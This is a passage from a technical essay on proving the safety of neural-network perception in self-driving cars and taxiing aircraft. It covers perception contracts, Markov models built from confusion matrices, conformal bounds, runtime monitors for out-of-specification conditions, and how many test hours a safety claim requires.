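A surrogate lets engineers analyse a complicated scene that has no hand-built model, covering every distance and speed in a range and whatever variation the generator has learned. If the proof fails for a group of cells, engineers can learn where to look before anyone has built the vehicle.

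Counterexamples are especially useful because engineers can check them without relying on the surrogate. In Serrano and colleagues' method, a counterexample gives the car's distance from the lane marker, such as about three metres, and its angle. An engineer can put a real car in that position and see whether the network fails. If it does, the fault is real, however crude the generated image was. Otherwise, the surrogate and the camera may differ at that position.

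This approach works best when the latent variables have a physical meaning. A tester can wait until the sun is 10° above the horizon, but can't set up a scene in which a GAN's third latent variable is 0.007. Some evidence suggests the approach can work outside a simulator, since researchers have found failures in other world models that also occurred in real robots.

A proof may add little if the goal is only to find failures. On the braking benchmark, random sampling found most of the failing runs, and engineers could have sampled in CARLA directly, though more slowly. The surrogate adds the verified cells, where no failure exists for any image it can generate. These are the results whose value depends most on its fidelity.

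## Can measured perception errors replace a model of the camera?

Engineers can measure the perception system's errors instead of modelling the camera. They run the system in many known states, compare its estimates with the true states, and summarise the errors. They then prove that the rest of the vehicle is safe for any errors that fit the summary. This works for networks far too large to verify, and nobody has to write a formula for rain or low sun. But the guarantee depends on whether the measured errors are typical of the conditions the vehicle will operate in, and no proof can establish that.

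### Perception contracts

A perception contract M lists, for each true state s, the set M(s) of estimates that the rest of the system must be able to handle. Mitra and colleagues divide the safety argument into two parts:

- **Conformance.** In every state s, the perception system's estimate lies in M(s).
- **Correctness.** If the vehicle is in a safe region and its controller acts on any estimate in M(s), the vehicle is still in the safe region one step later.

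If correctness and conformance both hold, a vehicle that starts in the safe region never leaves it. Existing tools can prove correctness for every allowed estimate because it involves only the controller and the vehicle's motion. Conformance involves the camera and the network, and engineers check it against data.

Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, built contracts for a simulated electric car that follows a lane four metres wide. A network called LaneNet finds the lane markings in each image, and further software turns them into the car's distance from the lane's centre and its angle. The researchers divided the positions within 1.2 metres and 15° of the centreline into as many as 160 cells. For each cell they took these steps:

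1. Fit a linear formula that predicts the average estimate from the true values. This captures any consistent bias.
2. Use a solver to find the unsafe estimate nearest to that average, meaning one that would make the controller break the safety requirement.
3. Allow every estimate that is closer to the average than the unsafe one.

In an invented example, the car is 0.5 metres from the centre, the average estimate is 0.6, and any estimate of 0.2 or less would make the car steer the wrong way. The contract then allows estimates between 0.2 and 1.0.

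The safety requirement, rather than the spread of the data, determines the size of the allowed set, so correctness holds by construction. Hsieh and colleagues also confirmed correctness by running a program verifier on the controller's code. They then used the data to measure how often the real network stays within the contract, a share they call precision.

They tested at least 300 images per cell, from roads with two, four and six lanes, by day and at dawn. With the finest division, several cells had a precision above 90%. By a standard statistical bound, the true precision p of a cell is related to the measured precision p̂ from N images by

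p ≥ p̂ − √(ln(1/δ) / 2N), with confidence 1 − δ.

With 300 images and 90% confidence, the margin is 0.062 for a single cell. Covering all 160 cells at once with the same confidence would widen the margin to about 0.11.

At 90% precision, the network would break the contract about once a second, because the simulated controller acts ten times a second. The proof doesn't cover what happens after a violation, though a violation need not cause an accident. Even if all 300 estimates in a cell met the contract, an exact calculation would rule out only violation rates above about 0.8%, or one violation every 13 seconds.

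Precision was lowest in the middle of the lane, where the car is safest. The requirement was that the car's combined error in position and angle must never increase, and when that error is almost zero, nearly any mistake increases it. When the researchers required only that the combined error stay below a fixed limit, the low scores disappeared from the middle of the lane but remained in the corners of the grid, where the car is at risk.

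Precision rose when Hsieh and colleagues tested only on two-lane roads, because the network's errors varied less. As with Tiler, covering fewer conditions makes the result look better. They warn that precision is not the probability that the system is safe, because they sampled positions and surroundings evenly, while in real driving some are more common than others.

### Searching for safe lighting

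A contract can also help engineers choose the conditions in which a system should operate. Mitra and colleagues describe a search that starts with a wide range of conditions and builds a contract for it. If the contract passes both tests, the search returns the range as safe. Otherwise it shrinks the range and repeats the process, always keeping at least one condition in which the system is known to work.

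*Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) applies this search to a simulated aircraft that lands using a camera. The simulation runs the actual vision software and varies the brightness of the surroundings and the position of a spotlight that represents the sun. The search produces a set of brightness levels and sun angles that are safe for automatic landing.

The search covers only the factors that the researchers chose to vary, so a wet runway could make one of the "safe" sun angles unsafe. A range may also pass by luck if the search tries many ranges against the same images, so engineers should test the final range on images that the search has not used.

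### From a table of errors to a Markov model

A contract treats every allowed error as equally possible. A probabilistic model also records how often each error occurs. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, built one for TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centreline of a taxiway. They divided the aircraft's position and heading into a few classes and ran the network on 11,108 images with known answers. For heading, the results were:

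| True heading | Images | Estimated straight | Estimated turned one way | Estimated turned the other way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 7,035 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Turned one way | 2,101 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Turned the other way | 1,972 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

Such a table is called a confusion matrix, and most developers produce one anyway. To turn it into a model of the closed loop, the researchers treat its percentages as probabilities. If the aircraft is straight, the model gives a 30.4% chance that the controller receives the estimate "turned one way" and steers accordingly. The new position and heading then determine which row applies next. Written out, the probability of moving from state s to state s′ is

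P(s, s′) = the sum of α(s, ŝ) over all estimates ŝ that make the controller move the aircraft from s to s′,

where α(s, ŝ) is the table's entry for true state s and estimate ŝ. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. A program called a probabilistic model checker can then calculate the chance that the aircraft ever strays more than 8 metres from the centreline or turns more than 35° away from it. The size of the model depends on the number of classes, not on the size of the network.

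One danger of this method is that the model treats the error with a 0% rate in the table as impossible. Finding no such error in 2,101 images is consistent with a true rate of up to 0.14%, at 95% confidence. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore also calculated confidence intervals for the final result. They assume that the images are independent samples from the conditions of use and that these conditions do not change.

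The model also draws each error independently of the previous ones. On a real taxiway, a shadow that causes an error in one image will probably cause one in the next. Suppose an aircraft leaves the taxiway only after three wrong estimates in a row, and 10% of estimates are wrong. If the errors are independent, the probability of three in a row is 0.1%. If one wrong estimate always leads to two more, the probability is closer to 10%.

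Modelling the whole loop helps show which errors matter. *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements*, a thesis chapter, considers a car that must stop at a crossing if a pedestrian is waiting and must not stop otherwise. It concludes that tuning a detector to miss as few pedestrians as possible may not make the whole system safer. Such tuning usually produces more false alarms, and in this example a needless stop also breaks the requirements.

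### Working backwards from safety

One can also start from the safety requirement and calculate what perception has to achieve. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023), the researchers remove the camera and the network from the model and let the estimates be anything at all. They first check that the controller is safe with perfect estimates, so that any remaining danger must come from perception. An algorithm then finds every way the system can break the requirement and works backwards to the estimates that made it unavoidable. Forbidding those estimates and nothing else leaves the weakest assumption, A. For any perception system,

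the perception system satisfies A ⟺ the complete system is safe.

A stronger assumption would reject some perception systems that are good enough, and a weaker one would accept some that are not.

Suppose a taxiway has five positions, numbered −2 to 2, and the aircraft leaves it at −3 or 3. At each step, the controller moves the aircraft one position towards the network's estimate of the centre. If the aircraft is at 2 and the network places it left of the centre, the controller moves it right, to 3. The same mistake at 1 moves it only to 2, where a correct estimate can still bring it back towards the centre. The weakest assumption that keeps the aircraft on the taxiway is therefore that the network never picks the wrong side at −2 or 2, even if it is wrong everywhere else.

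This assumption is a much more precise target than overall accuracy, and engineers can use it to see which states need the most test images. But the researchers consider it infeasible to prove that a real camera and network satisfy it, because of the network's size and the unpredictable surroundings. They suggest using the assumption to guide training and testing, or to monitor the estimates while the system runs.

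### Allowing for limited data

A confusion matrix based on a finite number of images is only an estimate. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, replace each probability with a range and let the model checker use the worst values in it. Their example is a car that brakes when a detector sees a stationary vehicle ahead. They build the ranges in three steps:

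1. Divide the distance to the obstacle into bins.
2. Calculate a confidence interval for the detection rate in each bin. To be 95% confident in all the intervals at once, they divide the 5% chance of error equally among the bins.
3. Widen each interval, because detection also varies within a bin. A bin covering 30 to 35 metres may have an average rate of 80% but a rate of only 75% at its far end. A smooth curve fitted to all the data shows how much to add.

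They prove that the range the model gives for the system's safety contains the true value with the chosen confidence. The proof assumes that the widening in the third step is large enough. This assumption is plausible if detection changes gradually with distance, but the data cannot guarantee it.

For a realistic test, they used the object detector YOLO11 in CARLA, with a red Toyota Prius as the obstacle. They collected 181,000 data points from 500 drives at 6 metres a second. They then ran the braking system 500 times from 50 metres away at 20 metres a second, and the car hit the obstacle in 330 of those runs. The method's range contained the 95% confidence interval for the true safety probability at every bin width they tried. The range from a model without confidence intervals never contained it, and the range from a model without the third step contained it only when the bins were small.

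The test checked whether the method would identify an obviously unsafe car as unsafe, and it did. But the data points are less informative than the same number of independent ones would be, because images taken a fraction of a second apart are very similar. A five-metre bin would hold about 4,300 data points, or eight or nine from each drive. If each drive contributes only one independent observation per bin, the confidence intervals should be about three times as wide.

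### A valid interval in the wrong weather

The confidence interval accounts for the limited number of test images, but not for how they differ from what the camera will see in use. Suppose engineers test a detector on 1,000 independent images taken in sunshine, and it misses the car ahead in 10 of them. The 95% confidence interval for the miss rate is 0.5% to 1.8%. If a crash requires three misses in a row, and misses are independent, the upper limit gives a probability of about 1 in 160,000 that the detector misses the car in three given consecutive images.

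In fog, the same detector misses 30% of cars, and the probability of three misses in a row is 1 in 37. The interval is still correct for sunny conditions. Testing 100,000 sunny images would narrow it to between about 0.9% and 1.1%, which would make the engineers more confident but wouldn't make the detector any safer in fog.

Adding fog to the data in the right proportion solves only part of the problem. If 5% of driving takes place in fog and the true miss rate in sunshine is 1%, the average miss rate is 2.45%. A Markov model that uses this average gives three misses in a row a probability of about 1 in 68,000. But fog lasts longer than three images. The true probability is

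0.95 × 0.01³ + 0.05 × 0.3³ ≈ 0.00135,

or about 1 in 740. The model is too optimistic by a factor of 92, even though its data represent the driving conditions perfectly.

In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) found the same effect in the TaxiNet data. The network classified the heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright images and 53.87% of the dark ones, so the 70% figure for the whole set is not accurate for either group. They then built a Markov model for each kind of lighting and joined the two in sequence. The table gives the worst-case probability of an error, meaning straying or turning too far, over two stretches of 20 steps each. The aircraft has at least a 90% chance of starting in the central position class with a straight heading.

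| Lighting | Probability of an error |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| All images pooled | 30.7% |

The pooled model in effect lets the light change at random from one step to the next. It makes the system look ten times worse than it is on a bright day and much better than it is in the dark.

Watson and colleagues also derive a bound for when nobody knows the order of the conditions. Suppose that, from any suitable starting point, each kind of stretch has an error probability of at most ε and leaves the aircraft at a suitable starting point for the next stretch. Then the probability of an error over k stretches, in any order, is at most

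1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

For bright stretches alone, the researchers found suitable starting points with ε = 1%, which gives an upper bound of 9.6% over ten stretches. When any stretch could be dark, ε was 30.6%, and the bound reaches 67% after three stretches. They caution that such high figures come from simplified models, but the comparison between lighting conditions is still informative.

Using a separate model for each condition is clearly better than pooling, but someone still has to list the conditions. An expert who lists only "bright" and "dark" omits fog, just as an expert writing a camera model might.

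### What the data have to represent

Using measured errors therefore moves the specification gap from the doubtful assumption that the real image belongs to g(s), which a hand-built or learned camera model requires, to the doubtful assumption that the test data represent the conditions of use. The specification still depends on the state space and the ground truth, since measuring an error requires knowing the true state.

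Aviation researchers have begun to write these conditions down before collecting images. The operational design domain in *LARD 2.0* covers approaches from 6,000 to 280 metres before the runway threshold, within 3° to either side and at vertical angles from 1.8° to 5.2°. Checking that a dataset covers these ranges is easy. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (2024) also lists conditions such as visibility, precipitation and types of sensor noise, which are much harder to sample evenly.

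Data that cover the whole range may still not reflect how often each part of it occurs. Aircraft are not spread evenly over the permitted cone, and the same paper recommends describing the usual flight paths too. A contract needs data from every part of the range, including the rare parts, and a Markov model also needs those data in the right proportions within each state.

### Conformal prediction

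Conformal prediction gives an error bound without assuming any particular distribution of errors. Engineers measure the errors on n calibration images and sort them from smallest to largest. For a 99% bound with 999 images, they take the 990th error. In general, they choose the error at position

⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up and α is the accepted chance of exceeding the bound. The error on a new image is then within the bound with a probability of at least 1 − α.

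The proof assumes that the new image is exchangeable with the calibration images, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new image's error is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 99% chance of being among the lowest 990. This holds for a network of any size or accuracy, though an inaccurate one will get a large bound.

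A foggy image is not exchangeable with 999 sunny ones, so the bound doesn't apply to it. Successive images from one drive are not exchangeable either. Engineers can treat each drive as a single data point and use its largest error, but then they need 999 drives instead of 999 images. The drives must also use the same controller, because a different one would take the car to different positions. Even when the images or drives are exchangeable, the 99% is an average over all conditions. A system could meet it by being right on all sunny images and wrong on all foggy ones, if fog makes up no more than 1% of driving.

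### Lowering the guarantee when conditions change

The method of Peper and colleagues, which uses new data to check whether an old model still fits, gives a nested guarantee:

Pr[ Pr(the system is safe) ≥ 1 − β ] ≥ 1 − γ.

The inner probability concerns what happens on a run, and the outer one concerns whether the model fits the new environment. With β = 0.1 and γ = 0.3, engineers can be 70% confident that at least 90% of runs will be safe. If they need a single number, they can multiply 0.7 by 0.9 to get an overall chance of at least 63% that a run will be safe.

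To calculate γ, the method first treats all possible error rates in a state as equally likely, then updates this distribution with the errors counted in the new environment. It draws many sets of error rates from the updated distribution. If 65% of these sets fall within the model's ranges, the confidence for that state is 65%.

In one experiment, a simulated agent had to reach a target whose position it could only estimate. The model divided the area into 576 squares, with 200 measured estimates for each. The proved probability of success from the starting point was at least 69%. Peper and colleagues then added a constant bias to the estimates to represent a changed environment. In four tests without bias, the confidence was between 0.65 and 0.78. In all ten tests with a bias of 2.45 to 3 units, it was 0.0000, and the agent's actual success rate fell from 51% at the smallest bias to 2.5%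 at the largest.

The separation is perfect, but the test was easy because the researchers excluded smaller biases. They could not tell whether those environments were outside the model. A slightly dirty lens is more like the excluded cases than like a bias that halves the success rate.

The reported confidence is also the median over all the squares, but the theorem requires the model to fit everywhere at once. Peper and colleagues chose the median because squares with little data gave very low values. But almost half the squares could fit badly without affecting it, including those next to a barrier, where an error matters most. Even the lowest value would be too high, because the chance that the model fits all 576 squares at once cannot exceed it and is usually much smaller. The median is a good warning sign that conditions have changed, but it cannot serve as the 1 − γ in the guarantee.

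## Can a system detect that it has left the verified conditions?

Peper and colleagues' check needs a batch of data from the new environment, along with the true states. A vehicle in use has to detect that it has left the verified conditions from the readings it has just taken, without knowing the true state. It can test whether a reading resembles those the proof covers, but the guarantee also requires the true state to be in S.

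### Checking an image against the boxes

Yang and Rinard reuse the boxes from Tiler's proof as a detector. The detector checks whether any box contains a new image, meaning that every pixel lies within that box's range. If none does, it flags the image as having no guarantee.

Searching all the boxes took an average of 1.04 seconds per image, during which a car travelling at 30 metres a second covers 31 metres. The network's own estimate can narrow the search. If an image lies in a tile's box, the network's output is within the global error bound of every true answer in that tile. For an output y*, the detector therefore only has to search tiles whose true answers overlap the interval

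[y* − e_global, y* + e_global].

The road network's bounds of 12.66 units and 7.13° narrow the search to about a third of the offsets and an eighth of the angles. Using both bounds leaves 4% of the tiles. The guided search took 0.04 seconds per image and gave the same results.

Yang and Rinard tested the detector on 500 valid images, 500 images with random noise added to every pixel, and 500 images of a wider road with a double centreline. It accepted all the valid images and flagged all the others.

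These results are less impressive than they look. The valid images had to pass, because the soundness theorem requires the boxes to contain every image that g can produce. The noisy images were easy to catch because the simulated sky is perfectly black, so if noise brightens a single sky pixel by one grey level, the image falls outside every box. A real camera's noise would trigger the same alarm constantly. Wider boxes would prevent this, but would also accept more images from outside the verified conditions. The changed road was a harder test, but it was only one kind of change, and a large one.

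The method also slows down as the state space grows. Extending the proof to cover 100 intervals of camera height would raise the total to 96 million boxes, and even the guided search would take about four seconds unless the network also estimated the height.

### Monitoring activity inside the network

Another approach is to monitor the network's internal activity instead of the pixels. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019) applies this to a network developed by Audi, which uses camera images to compute the next point a car should drive to. The researchers wanted to prove that the network never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends to the right. Nobody can define "bends to the right" as a condition on pixels, so they took these steps:

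1. Train a small classifier to recognise a right-hand bend from the activity of neurons near the network's output.
2. Run the training images through the network and record each of these neurons' lowest and highest values.
3. Prove that no combination of values within these ranges makes the classifier report a right-hand bend while the network suggests steering far left.
4. In use, raise a warning whenever a neuron leaves its recorded range.

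The proof covers only the last few layers, so it can handle a network much too large to verify as a whole. The recorded ranges also exclude strange inputs. When the researchers allowed every possible image, the verifier always found counterexamples that no camera would capture on a road, such as images without any texture.

Separate ranges for each neuron were often too loose. Suppose two neurons each vary from 0 to 10 in training but never differ by more than 1. Their separate ranges still allow one to be 0 while the other is 10. The researchers therefore sometimes also recorded the range of the difference between neighbouring neurons and monitored that.

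Using data from one stretch of a German motorway, they proved the property about steering far left. They could not prove that the network never suggests going straight on a right-hand bend, and they suspect the network itself was the main reason. The proof doesn't cover bends that the classifier fails to recognise.

For some properties, such as whether there was traffic in the next lane, the classifier did little better than chance. The researchers attribute this to the last layers discarding information the network doesn't need for its output. This is also a problem for the monitor, which can't react to an unfamiliar vehicle if those layers contain no information about it.

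Such monitors also need access to the network's internal values. In the interview study *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023), four practitioners said they could only treat the network as a black box, in some cases because of intellectual property. Five had trouble defining what to monitor, partly because it was unclear how a network's confidence relates to whether it is right.

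### Learning which conditions are safe

A monitor can also check the surroundings instead of the image. In *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021) built one for TaxiNet, the Boeing network that keeps an aircraft on the centreline. They described its operating conditions in Scenic, a programming language for random scenes, and varied the time of day, clouds, rain, and the aircraft's starting position and heading.

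The researchers ran 500 simulations and labelled each moment by whether the aircraft would stay close enough to the centreline shortly afterwards. They trained a decision tree on these labels to predict when the aircraft would stray too far, early enough to switch to a safer controller. They gave extra weight to missed dangers, so the tree raised more false alarms but missed fewer cases in which the aircraft left the runway.

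The first monitor used only the weather, the time and the starting position. It raised most of its alarms on clear afternoons, when the aircraft's shadow caused the network to make errors. The aircraft still left the runway in many simulations, near the markers 1,000 feet along it, where long black skid marks covered the centreline. The monitor's inputs did not include skid marks, and Torfah and colleagues then added them. In the example run they show, the new monitor handed over control after ten time steps on the marks, and the safe controller steered the aircraft back towards the centre.

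The first monitor therefore had a specification gap of its own. The researchers found it only because the simulator happened to draw skid marks.

A variable also has to be measurable while the system is running. Mitra and colleagues point out that a simulator knows the exact positions of other vehicles, but a real car may not. Perception contracts have a similar problem, because checking whether an estimate lies in M(s) requires knowing the true state s.

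*Learning Contextual Runtime Monitors for Safe AI-Based Autonomy* (Luque-Cerpa, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses such a monitor to choose between several camera-based controllers, since one may be better in rain and another at night. The monitor estimates each controller's probability of a safety violation from conditions such as the weather, and picks the controller with the lowest probability. If none appears safe enough, it switches to a verified fallback. In two simulated driving scenarios, this approach was safer and performed better than methods that ignored the conditions.

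Luque-Cerpa and colleagues also prove a limit on how much worse the learned monitor can be than the best one of the same mathematical form. But if the monitor has no input for skid marks, even the best monitor of that form may miss them.

### Combining confidence in several assumptions

A closed-loop proof usually rests on several assumptions, and a system can monitor each one separately. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) estimate the probability that each assumption holds and combine the results. If a proof needs two independent assumptions and the system is 90% confident in each, the combined confidence is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. If the proof needs only one of two sensors to work, and the system is 90% confident in each, the combined confidence is 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 99%. This calculation assumes that the sensors fail independently,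 so 99% would be far too optimistic if fog could blind both at once.

The method was tested on two simulated systems. In one, an underpowered car had to climb a hill within a time limit. In the other, an underwater vehicle had to stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipeline, and one of its fins sometimes jammed. In each system, one monitor estimated whether the vehicle had started in, or was currently in, a state that the proof covered. The other checked whether the last few observations fitted the assumed model of the vehicle's motion and sensors.

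The table shows how well each monitor predicted safety. The score is the chance that the monitor gives a randomly chosen safe case a higher confidence than a randomly chosen unsafe one, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Monitor | Car | Underwater vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| State only | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Fit with the model only | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Product of the two | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Combination learned from joint data | 0.76 | 0.92 |

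Combining the monitors helped, though for the underwater vehicle the product was only slightly better than the best single monitor. The confidence values were also imprecise, and in the worst range the product overstated the actual rate of safe outcomes by about 18 percentage points in both systems. That may be accurate enough for an early warning, but not for deciding that a guarantee applies. Neither system used a camera, so the results don't show how well the method would work with images.

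With this approach, engineers don't need a list of everything that could go wrong. A jammed fin and a tangled rope could both make the vehicle turn too slowly, and the monitor could detect the slow turn without identifying the cause. It can only detect problems that affect something it measures.

### Limits on any detector

No check on the image could have detected that the camera was mounted too high on the larger road, because a state that the specification covers produces the same image. A detector based on the network's internal activity couldn't have detected it either, because the network computes that activity from the image.

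With a noisy sensor, two states may produce the same reading only some of the time. Let p(x) and q(x) be the probabilities of reading x under covered and omitted conditions. Accepting x adds q(x) to the rate of missed detections, and rejecting it adds p(x) to the rate of false alarms. Whatever the detector does,

false-alarm rate + miss rate ≥ the sum of min(p(x), q(x)) over all readings x.

If this overlap is 30%, a detector with a false-alarm rate of 1% must miss at least 29% of the readings from omitted conditions.

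Learning a detector is harder still, because the training data contain no examples of the unknown inputs. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extend their 2022 results. They call detection learnable if some algorithm, trained only on known data, approaches the performance of the best available detector as the data grow, at a rate guaranteed for every case under consideration. They prove that, unless the set of available detectors is trivial, detection is not learnable when known and unknown inputs can have any distributions.

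One reason is that known and unknown sources can produce the same image. When they do, the best decision depends on how common the unknown source is, and the training data contain no information about that.

Detection can be unlearnable even when known and unknown inputs never overlap. Fang and colleagues prove this for sets of detectors that meet three conditions: the set has limited complexity (finite VC dimension), every input is flagged by at least one of its detectors, and there is no upper limit on how many different inputs its detectors can accept. Ordinary neural networks generally meet the first condition.

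Fang and colleagues also identify cases in which detection is learnable, including some where the unknown images differ clearly from the known ones in content and style. For a finite number of known distributions, they prove that detection is learnable exactly when each distribution has a single detector that can come arbitrarily close to the best possible performance on both the known inputs and every unknown distribution considered. They conclude that we shouldn't expect one detector to work everywhere. Their unknown inputs belong to new classes, so the theorems don't directly describe a familiar road seen from a different height, but the same problem of overlap arises.

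Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that several of the negative results become positive under a weaker definition of learnability. Roughly, this definition allows the amount of data needed to vary from case to case, instead of requiring one amount to suffice for all. However, engineers may not know which case they are in, or when they have enough data.

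False alarms are a practical problem even for a good detector. Suppose one reading in 100,000 comes from outside the verified conditions, and a detector flags 99% of those readings but also 1% of the others. Then only about one alarm in 1,000 is genuine. At ten readings a second, the detector raises a false alarm every ten seconds on average.

### Other sensors, earlier readings and a fallback

A second sensor helps only if it responds differently to states that the first cannot distinguish. A second camera at the same height might not separate the two roads that look identical. The sensors should also fail for different reasons, since dirt on a windscreen can affect every camera behind it.

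Comparing estimates over time can reveal errors that a single estimate can't. If an aircraft taxis at 5 metres a second with a heading error of at most 10°, it can move sideways by no more than 0.87 metres in a second. If the estimated offset changes by 3 metres in that time, at least one of the estimates must be wrong. But this comparison can't detect an error that is always the same size and in the same direction.

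Mitra and colleagues describe monitors based on the weakest assumptions about perception that keep a system safe. Those assumptions normally refer to the true state, so the researchers rewrite them to refer only to the sequence of estimates. The monitor can then run on the vehicle without access to the vehicle's true position.

Once a detector raises an alarm, the system needs a safe response. The usual design, called Simplex, has a high-performance controller, a simpler verified one, and a module that switches between them. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) presents this design as a way to contain a neural controller that engineers can't fully verify beforehand.

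The fallback must be safe without relying on the perception that has failed. If fog blocks the camera's view, a fallback that steers by the camera is useless. Stopping may not need the camera, but the car in the earlier braking example still needs 64 metres to stop from 30 metres a second. If the detector needs a second of readings before it raises the alarm, the car travels another 30 metres first. A proof that stopping is safe would have to assume that the next 94 metres are clear, that the brakes work on the current surface, and that the driver behind can stop too.

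These assumptions are themselves a specification, which can also omit states. Cruise's pull-over manoeuvre was meant to be a safe response to a collision, but it did not allow for a person under the car. Torfah and colleagues used a simple program as the safe controller in place of a human pilot, so their simulations don't show whether a real pilot would take over in time.

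## What safety claim does such a proof support?

A proof about perception supports the claim that the error stays below a stated limit if the vehicle stays within the specification and the specification matches the world. People often omit these conditions when they describe such results. Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* reports that Mitra's team "managed to prove the safety of lane-tracking capabilities for cars". Only later does the article add that the vehicle has to stay within a certain range of uncertainty, and that the researchers have to have determined that range accurately enough. In the team's lane-keeping study, Hsieh and colleagues only measured how often the network stayed within its range.

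### Writing out the conditions

For Yang and Rinard's road network, the overbroad claim would be "the network is proved safe". Their theorem supports something closer to this:

> The network estimates the camera's offset to within 12.66 units of the true value for every offset from −40 to 40 units and every viewing angle from −60° to 60°, when the camera photographs an empty, straight road with the specified dimensions and brightness, without noise, from 20 units above the surface.

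The longer version includes the state space, the observation process, the ground truth and the tolerance. It leaves out safety because a safety claim requires several more conditions, each of which needs its own evidence.

| Condition | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The proof contains no mistake | A second solver or an independent proof checker |
| The car runs the network that the proof is about | Version records, and a new proof after each update |
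| The car's state is in S | Driving records, limits on where and when the car operates, run-time checks |
| The camera's readings are in g(s) | Real images from independently measured positions |
| λ(s) is the answer the car needs | Independent measurements, and an analysis of how the controller uses the estimate |
| An error of Δ does no harm | A closed-loop proof, and tests of the vehicle model behind it |

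Most of this evidence is empirical, so it can make a condition likely but not certain, and the doubts can add up. An engineer who is 99% confident in each of the six conditions can be only 94% confident that all six hold, unless there is reason to think that the conditions fail together.

### Where the remaining risk lies

The risk from driving can be divided by what the specification has to do with it. Some hours fall entirely inside an accurate specification, some include an omitted state, and in others the car stays in S but g or λ is wrong. The total chance of harm per hour is

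R = p_in · r_in + p_out · r_out + p_wrong · r_wrong

where each p is the share of hours of that kind and each r is the chance that such an hour ends in harm.

Suppose that 0.1% of hours include an omitted state and that 1% of those end in harm. The middle term is then 0.001 × 0.01, or one harmful event per 100,000 hours. A fleet of 1,000 cars each driving ten hours a day would have one every ten days. A better proof cannot change this figure, because the proof affects only the first term.

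That first term may still be worth reducing. If one hour in 10,000 inside the specification used to end in harm, and the proof leads engineers to remove every cause, the total rate falls from 11 events per 100,000 hours to one. After that, tightening Δ would not lower the rate further, but the engineers could still lower it by adding states to S, keeping the car away from omitted states, or making its behaviour in those states less dangerous. For example, Waymo's decision to keep its cars away from places with a high flood risk reduces p_out without a new theorem.

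Unlike an omitted state, a wrong specification may affect every hour of driving. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a manufacturer has specified the wrong camera height, and that the mistake would cause harm once per 1,000 hours. The average is one event per 100,000 hours, but no fleet would experience that rate, because this risk is zero if the specification is right and a hundred times the average in every car if it is wrong. The manufacturer should therefore report the chance of a wrong specification separately instead of combining it into a single rate.

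Aircraft have much stricter limits. Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, explains the usual figure of one catastrophic failure per billion hours. A fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years accumulates about 10 million hours. If a catastrophe can happen in 100 different ways, and none should happen in the fleet's lifetime, each can have a rate of at most about 10⁻⁹ per hour. With the same 1% chance of harm in an omitted state, the whole fleet could spend only about one hour outside the specification in 33 years.

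### How many hours of testing would it take?

If the true rate of harm is p per hour, the chance of driving n hours without any harm is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn). This chance falls to 5% when

n = ln(20) / p ≈ 3 / p.

To support a claim of at most one harmful event per 100,000 hours with 95% confidence, engineers need about 300,000 hours of driving without one. A hundred cars driving ten hours a day would take 300 days to log those hours. If one harmful event occurs, the engineers need about 474,000 hours in total. If they respond by changing the software, the earlier hours may no longer count.

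For a rate of 10⁻⁹, the same formula gives 3 billion hours. Rushby cites an estimate that a suitable test campaign could take 114,000 years, and puts the practical limit of random testing at a failure rate of about 10⁻⁴.

Measuring the two parts of the out-of-specification risk separately does not reduce the driving needed if engineers have to wait for omitted states to occur on the road. Showing that fewer than 1% of hours with an omitted state end in harm takes 300 such hours without harm. If omitted states turn up in 0.1% of hours, collecting those 300 hours takes 300,000 hours of driving, the same amount as measuring the risk as a whole. Engineers can create the situations much faster on a test track, but only the ones they have thought of.

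### Using a proof to reduce the testing

A proof can shorten testing by giving engineers a reason to trust the system beforehand. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) calculate by how much in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, requires only a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that a car has met its safety goal. It then uses the probability distribution least favourable to the car among all those that fit this belief.

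Let θ be the prior confidence that the fatality rate is no higher than the goal ε. The engineers want to show that it is below a looser limit p. When testing produces no fatalities, the least favourable distribution puts the good cases exactly at ε and the bad ones just above p, where they are hardest to tell apart from acceptable ones. After n miles, the odds that the car meets the limit are then

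θ / (1 − θ) × ((1 − ε) / (1 − p))ⁿ.

These odds have to reach 19 to 1 for 95% confidence. In Zhao and colleagues' example, p is the 2013 fatality rate for American drivers, 1.09 per 100 million miles, and ε is one hundredth of that.

| Confidence before testing | Odds before testing | Factor that testing must supply | Fatality-free miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.1 | 69 million |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 171 | 476 million |
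| Classical method, no prior belief | – | – | 275 million |

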